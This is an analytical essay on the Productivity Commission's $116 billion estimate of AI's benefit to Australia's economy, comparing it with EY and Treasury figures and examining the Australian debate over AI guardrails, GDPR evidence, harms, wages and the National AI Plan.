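The Qldr's *Tax changes won’t deliver productivity or GDP boost* reports that the Reserve Bank is less optimistic than the Treasury and assumes medium-term productivity growth of 0.7% a year. That happens to equal the past decade's average growth of 0.3% plus the Commission's estimated gain from AI, about 0.4 percentage points a year. So a forecaster could accept the Commission's estimate in full and still think the Treasury's assumption is much too high.

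### EY's $116 billion

*AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia's economy*, published by the accounting and consulting firm EY in August 2026, forecasts that AI could add between $95 billion and $116 billion to GDP by 2036. The upper figure matches the Commission's estimate but is not independent confirmation of it, because the two rest on related productivity assumptions. EY's accompanying article, *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia*, describes its assumptions as "broadly consistent" with the Commission's analysis.

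EY estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each occupation and put the results through a model of the whole economy. Its central case is a 2.2% rise in multifactor productivity. The low and high cases make the productivity gains 10% smaller or larger, which gives 2.0% and 2.4%. This range is much narrower than the Commission's 0.5% to 13% and reflects almost none of the uncertainty about adoption.

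EY's model is more informative about how productivity gains affect GDP. In its high case, a 2.4% gain in multifactor productivity raises GDP by 3.2%, while the Commission gets a 4.3% rise from a 2.3% gain. The dollar amounts match only because EY applies its percentage to the larger economy it expects in 2036, about $3.6 trillion. On that base, the Commission's 4.3% would be worth about $157 billion. If each percentage point of multifactor productivity added as much to GDP as it does in EY's model, the Commission's 2.3% gain would be worth only about $80 billion in the 2023-24 economy.

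Investment probably explains much of the difference. The Commission's conversion requires the stock of equipment and buildings to grow in line with output. EY expects annual investment to be 3.2% to 3.9% higher, but higher investment takes many years to raise the whole stock by the same percentage. EY's result also includes 36,000 to 44,000 additional jobs, so output per worker rises by less than GDP. EY's model is therefore a reason to think $116 billion is too high for the first decade, even if 2.3% is right.

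In CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia’s flat productivity* (June 2026), Danielle Wood said that business investment had not really recovered since the global financial crisis, which meant "less technology, less capital per worker". She still expected AI to be able to boost productivity meaningfully, depending on how widely businesses adopt it.

### Productivity since the estimate

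The gain has not yet appeared in measured productivity. Labour productivity has grown by an average of less than 0.3% a year since 2015, compared with a 60-year average of 1.6%, according to Capital Brief's report on the Commission's bulletin for March 2026. GDP per hour worked then fell by 0.6% in the March quarter and by 0.2% over the year to June.

The latest national accounts are a little better. GDP rose by 0.3% in the September quarter and by 1.9% over the year, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026). Spending on data centres grew strongly, but imports offset part of its contribution to growth. Westpac judged in *The Myth-Buster National Accounts* (2026) that productivity growth was "tracking at a reasonable pace".

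None of this can confirm or refute the Commission's estimate yet. A gain that arrived evenly would add about 0.1 percentage points to quarterly growth in output per hour, and output per hour fell by six times that in the March quarter. Gains from earlier technologies came late, and if AI's gain comes late in the decade, several years of flat productivity would still be consistent with the estimate.

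Differences between industries may provide an earlier test. The Treasury finds that AI adoption is highest in information and telecommunications, professional services, and finance and insurance. In the Commission's March bulletin, labour productivity grew fastest over the year in manufacturing (1.7%), followed by information media and telecommunications and agriculture (both 1.5%), so only one of the leading adopters was among the top three. One year of industry data is too noisy to prove much, but if AI is going to raise productivity by as much as the Commission expects, productivity in finance and professional services should start growing faster than in other industries well before 2035.

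## What the estimate can say about the cost of regulating AI

The Commission's argument about regulation starts from its estimate that AI could bring a large economic benefit. The Commission adds that badly designed rules could reduce that benefit, and that existing law already covers many of the harms AI may cause because few of them are wholly new. It concludes that governments should look for gaps in existing law first and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

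Two recommendations in the Productivity Commission's final report put this into practice. Under Recommendation 1.1, the government would complete, publish and act on "gap analyses", reviews of whether existing law covers the harms that a use of AI may cause. Recommendation 1.2 would allow AI-specific rules only where adapting existing law would not be enough and technology-neutral rules are unworkable or too weak. A technology-neutral rule targets a harm, whatever technology causes it. A ban on discriminating against job applicants, for example, applies whether or not the employer uses software to do it. The Commission accepts that such rules sometimes fall short. Australia requires imported car models to meet detailed design standards, for example, because general law would not deal adequately with defects.

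The third premise is partly a prediction of what the gap analyses will find. The Commission lists only three completed reviews, by the health department, the Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although terms such as "manufacturer" may need amending. The Treasury found a similar problem in consumer law. Sexual deepfakes are a fourth example. They were rare until AI made them common, and in 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. These examples support the Commission's preference for amending general law, but they cover a small part of the economy.

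### The guardrails and the $116 billion

In September 2024, the government proposed ten binding requirements for high-risk AI, known as the mandatory guardrails. They would have turned a set of voluntary standards on testing, risk management and transparency into law. In its August 2025 interim report, the Commission called for a pause on this work until the gap analyses were complete.

The press reported the proposed pause alongside the estimate. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported that the Commission wanted the pause "given [AI's] potential economic benefits", and gave the $116 billion figure in the next paragraph. *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (Pollock, 2025) followed the Commission's warning about poorly designed regulation with the 2.3% and 4.3% figures. A reader could easily have concluded that the guardrails put the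 whole $116 billion at risk, but the Commission never claimed this.

The Commission's objections to the guardrails do not depend on the size of the benefit, and would apply equally if AI were worth $26 billion. The Commission objected that the guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use, even where existing law already dealt with the risk. They would also have treated all general-purpose AI above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included ordinary chatbots. And they would have regulated processes, such as testing, instead of outcomes. *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), by the law firm Allens, similarly summarised the case for a pause as a concern about duplicated and poorly targeted rules.

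One piece of the Commission's evidence suggests that the guardrails would have been fairly cheap for some firms. Larger organisations said in submissions that they already followed similar practices, though the mandatory version would also have required formal assessments to certify compliance.

### Total benefit, cost of a rule and harm avoided

Judging an AI rule requires three quantities: the total benefit of AI, the part of that benefit the rule would remove, and the harm the rule would prevent. The Productivity Commission estimates only the first. The Commission states in its modelling appendix that it "has not been able to directly estimate" the effects of its proposed AI and privacy reforms.

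Figure B.1 in the same appendix shows the distinction. It lists the $13 billion a year from better use of data under "direct benefits", because the Commission attributes that gain to its own proposals. The $116 billion appears under "policy footprint", the size of the activity that a policy affects, as does the more than $2 billion a year that businesses spend on privacy compliance. Similarly, the footprint of highway policy is the value of all the freight on the highway, but resurfacing the road would be worth far less. The Commission reasonably calls its footprint figures "useful benchmarks", but the chapter containing the regulatory argument does not mention the distinction between footprint and benefit.

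A rule that removed 1% of the gain from AI would cost about $1.2 billion a year by the end of the decade. In the Commission's formula, the gain would fall by that much if firms used AI in 69.3% of exposed tasks instead of 70%. Whether the rule was worthwhile would depend on how much harm it prevented. The government has paid $2.4 billion to victims of Robodebt, a scheme that used a crude algorithm to issue welfare debts, so a rule that prevented one failure of that size every two years would roughly pay for itself. If AI were worth only $26 billion a year, the same 1% would cost $260 million a year, and preventing one such failure every nine years would be enough.

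Delay could be much more expensive. If the gain would otherwise build evenly over ten years, postponing all of it by one year would reduce total output over the decade by $116 billion. On the other hand, a rule that made people more willing to use AI could have a negative cost. The Commission itself says that consistent and reliable regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to adopt AI. (The calculations in these two paragraphs are the author's, not the Commission's.)

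### Evidence from European data protection

The Commission's main evidence that regulation can suppress innovation is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Studies it cites found that European firms cut data storage by 26% and venture investment in technology fell by 24%, both relative to the United States. Another found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. The profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points, and there is some evidence that innovation shifted from radical new products to small improvements.

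The Commission notes several limits to this evidence. Most of the studies cover a short period, and firms may have adapted since. Changes in market concentration may explain some of the effects, though not the overall result. The comparisons could understate the damage, because many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR.

Even if the estimates are accurate, they do not show how much of AI's benefit a rule would remove. None of these results measures productivity across the economy. Some of the fall in data storage was also an intended effect of the law, which requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need. A count of missing apps does not distinguish useful services from those that depended on collecting data unnecessarily.

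The GDPR also has a broader scope than the guardrails, because it applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, whereas the guardrails were meant for high-risk uses. The proposal to treat powerful general-purpose models as high-risk is closer to the GDPR in scope, because it could have affected the chatbots millions of people use for ordinary work. But most of those models come from overseas developers, so the cost to Australia would depend on whether they complied, raised prices or withheld products.

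The direct cost of compliance is easier to compare with the benefit of AI. In one survey the Commission cites, large firms spent an average of more than US$3 million on the transition to the GDPR. For a firm with 5,000 employees, the smallest size in that group, US$3 million is US$600 per employee. If AI rules cost about as much, a 1% rise in productivity, which the Commission values at $150 per worker per month, could cover the cost within a year. Smaller firms faced a proportionally higher burden under the GDPR, so exempting them or giving them simple templates would avoid part of the problem. The larger worry is that regulation would stop firms from developing some products, a loss that compliance surveys can't measure.

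The GDPR studies also leave out the harm the law prevented, an objection Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) made in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* on behalf of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They point out that the average data breach costs an Australian organisation about $4 million. This figure doesn't measure how many breaches the GDPR stopped, but it does show why we can't judge whether the law was worthwhile from its costs alone. Their other counterexample, that California leads the world in technology despite strict privacy rules, is weak because California was a centre of the industry decades before it passed its consumer privacy law in 2018.

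### Businesses waiting for clarity

The Commission also relies on statements from businesses. The Australian Information Industry Association said a "wait-and-see effect" was dampening investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know what had happened to the guardrails, when they might take effect and who would be legally responsible. Montu, a healthcare company, feared regulatory overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

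These are the views of interested parties, not measurements of lost investment. They also describe two costs, one from burdensome rules and one from uncertainty. Burdensome rules make AI less profitable, and governments can reduce that cost by regulating less. Uncertainty makes firms wait to invest, and governments can reduce it either by ruling out new laws or by passing clear ones. Much of the testimony is about uncertainty, which a pause of unknown length would have prolonged.

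*AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from the Human Technology Institute and the e61 Institute, an economic research organisation, explains why uncertainty about future rules could be expensive. Firms often have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they benefit from AI, and they can't recover everything they spent if the rules change. The less certain they are about future rules, the more they gain by waiting. Clear rules can therefore raise adoption, even if complying with them costs money.

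However, Brennan and colleagues do not favour detailed AI legislation. They expect rules like those in the EU's AI Act to become outdated quickly and to burden small firms most, and they prefer technology-neutral law, as the Commission does. They disagree with governments that do too little, because public pressure may force sudden new laws if serious harms occur, and states may legislate separately in the meantime. New South Wales and Victoria were already changing their laws on workplace surveillance. They think technology-neutral law will provide certainty only if regulators have enough money and give firms clear guidance.

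The Commission responds to calls for economy-wide rules by arguing that new and untested laws usually raise uncertainty, because courts have to interpret them and they may overlap with existing laws. That is probably right for the first few years, but less clear over a decade. Brennan and colleagues do not resolve this, because their evidence is about economic and policy uncertainty in general and they do not estimate its effect on AI adoption.

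### Whether benefits and harms received equal scrutiny

Davis and colleagues argue that the Commission accepted speculative benefits but was sceptical of harms, even those that had already occurred. The criticism is fair in one important respect, because the Commission put a dollar value on AI's benefit but not on its harms. The final report describes the risks at length, including discrimination, errors in health care and help for criminals, but still does not estimate their cost.

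Their submission outlines how to estimate the harm from AI by combining how widely organisations use it in important decisions, how often the systems fail or people misuse them, and how much damage results. The high adoption rate that the Commission assumes raises its estimate of the benefit, but if AI fails at the same rate, wider use also means more harm.

Davis and colleagues are less convincing when they supply their own numbers. They suggest that AI could add about $500 million a year to scam losses, based on a reported increase of more than 25% in early 2025. But by their figures, total scam losses fell from $2.7 billion in 2023 to just over $2 billion in 2024, while AI was becoming more widely available. The $500 million is also an estimate of total harm, just as the $116 billion is an estimate of total benefit. Scammers already break the law, so a rule requiring companies to test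 high-risk AI would probably prevent only a small part of that harm.

Robodebt is a similarly limited example because, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge, it wasn't an AI system. An AI-specific law might have missed it, which supports having rules for all automated decisions. Davis and colleagues also want the government to adopt such rules, following the royal commission into the scheme. They misread the $116 billion as a ten-year total, but this doesn't affect their main point. Their proposal for independent modelling of AI's harms would fill the most obvious gap in the Commission's analysis.

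Davis and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about timing. They would limit the gap analysis to the areas of greatest risk and develop the guardrails at the same time. The guardrails would be a "framework" law, setting default definitions and rules that other laws could depart from. The law would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its effects, unless they can show otherwise.

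The Productivity Commission replies that guardrails written in parallel with the gap analyses could not draw on their findings, so nobody could say how the guardrails fitted with other laws. It adds that a single approach to legal liability would be too rigid, because it would be unnecessary for some uses and insufficient for others. This is a good argument against the guardrails as the government proposed them but a weaker one against a law that gives way to more specific rules, although the framework would still impose the kind of process requirements the Commission objects to.

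Waiting also has drawbacks, which the Commission acknowledges by calling the gap analyses urgent, but it sets no deadline for them. Many of the child-safety groups, unions and other participants who opposed a delay argued that AI was developing too quickly for the community to go without dedicated legislation.

### Advanced AI as an exception

Another objection is that the Commission's principles are sound for most technologies but not for the most capable AI. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), the nonprofit research organisation Gradient Institute argues that the recommendations would read just as well if "AI" were replaced with some new, well-understood form of transport. It considers this a flaw because, in its view, advanced AI improves at an unpredictable pace, has too many uses to regulate one at a time, and works in ways that even its developers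 do not understand well.

The review that the Commission holds up as an example for others shows why pace could be a problem. The Therapeutic Goods Administration carried it out in 2024 and 2025, then proposed further consultation on the details during 2025 and 2026. That timetable suits redefining "manufacturer" but could be much too slow for a system that gains a dangerous ability from one version to the next.

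Gradient Institute's priority is a national scientific body to study advanced AI, measure its risks and advise the government. It does not conclude that Australia needed broad mandatory rules immediately. The Commission does not discuss Gradient Institute's submission in its AI chapter, but it welcomes the government's new AI Safety Institute, which will monitor and test emerging AI and work with regulators. This meets part of Gradient Institute's request, and how much it meets depends on how much research the new institute can do.

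The $116 billion estimate is of little use in this part of the debate. It is for fairly limited AI, so it can't be used to judge what much more capable systems would be worth or what damage they might do.

### Wages and costs outside GDP

GDP per person is an average, so a gain of $4,400 per person does not mean that everyone will receive $4,400. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), a union, calls the assumption that productivity gains automatically reach wages "increasingly tenuous".

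On the Commission's figures, workers would receive about $61 billion of the $116 billion if they kept their 53% share of national income. If AI reduced their share by one percentage point, to 52%, their gain would fall to about $34 billion. (This is the author's arithmetic.) Their share could plausibly fall, because a technology that replaces labour can shift income towards the owners of capital. But the historical record is more reassuring than MEAA suggests. Brennan and colleagues report that labour productivity growth explains most of the past increase in Australians' real incomes, though they warn that a narrow group could still capture the gains.

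Per Capita's *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) lists problems that are often left out of the productivity debate, including harm to workers, breaches of privacy and copyright, and inequality. GDP misses much of this. A scam, for instance, mostly moves money from a victim to a criminal, and the victim's distress has no market price. Per Capita therefore has good reason to say that policymakers should not judge AI by productivity alone.

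It is less clear that these concerns justify the guardrails. Testing and transparency requirements could reduce discrimination or privacy breaches, but they would do little to raise wages or retrain people who lose their jobs. Taxes, employment law and training are more direct remedies. In Per Capita's *AI is the not silver bullet to a sluggish economy* (2025), Jordan Guiao goes further, calling for a national AI Act under an AI commissioner, partly to distribute the benefits evenly, but does not explain how the act would do this.

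Copyright was the most heated of these disputes. In its interim report, the Commission raised the idea of letting developers train AI on copyrighted work without permission, and MEAA's *Productivity Commission's shortsighted recommendations are a blueprint for theft* (2025) condemned the report the day it came out. In its final report, the Commission called changes to copyright law premature and recommended three years of monitoring. If an overseas developer uses an Australian author's book without paying, the author loses a possible fee, but the $116 billion figure stays the same.

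### The National AI Plan

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government moved away from the mandatory guardrails. The plan relies on what it calls "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" to deal with harms from AI. In its final report, the Productivity Commission welcomed the change and dropped its separate recommendation for a pause. It called the guardrails a "previous" proposal and named them in recommendation 1.2 as an example of regulation that should be a last resort. It also asked the government to commit explicitly to that principle, which would make the position clearer to businesses.

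The decision matched the Commission's advice, but that does not show that the $116 billion estimate persuaded the government, and the Commission does not claim that it did. Business groups had also argued for delay, and other countries had not settled on a common approach. By the Commission's count, countries with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the combined GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, while those without any AI-specific law in force produced 49%.

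If Australia relies on existing law, the gap analyses will have to cover more, because Australians can't count on foreign rules to protect them. Davis and colleagues give the example of Meta, which let European users opt out of having their data used to train its AI but did not offer Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it.
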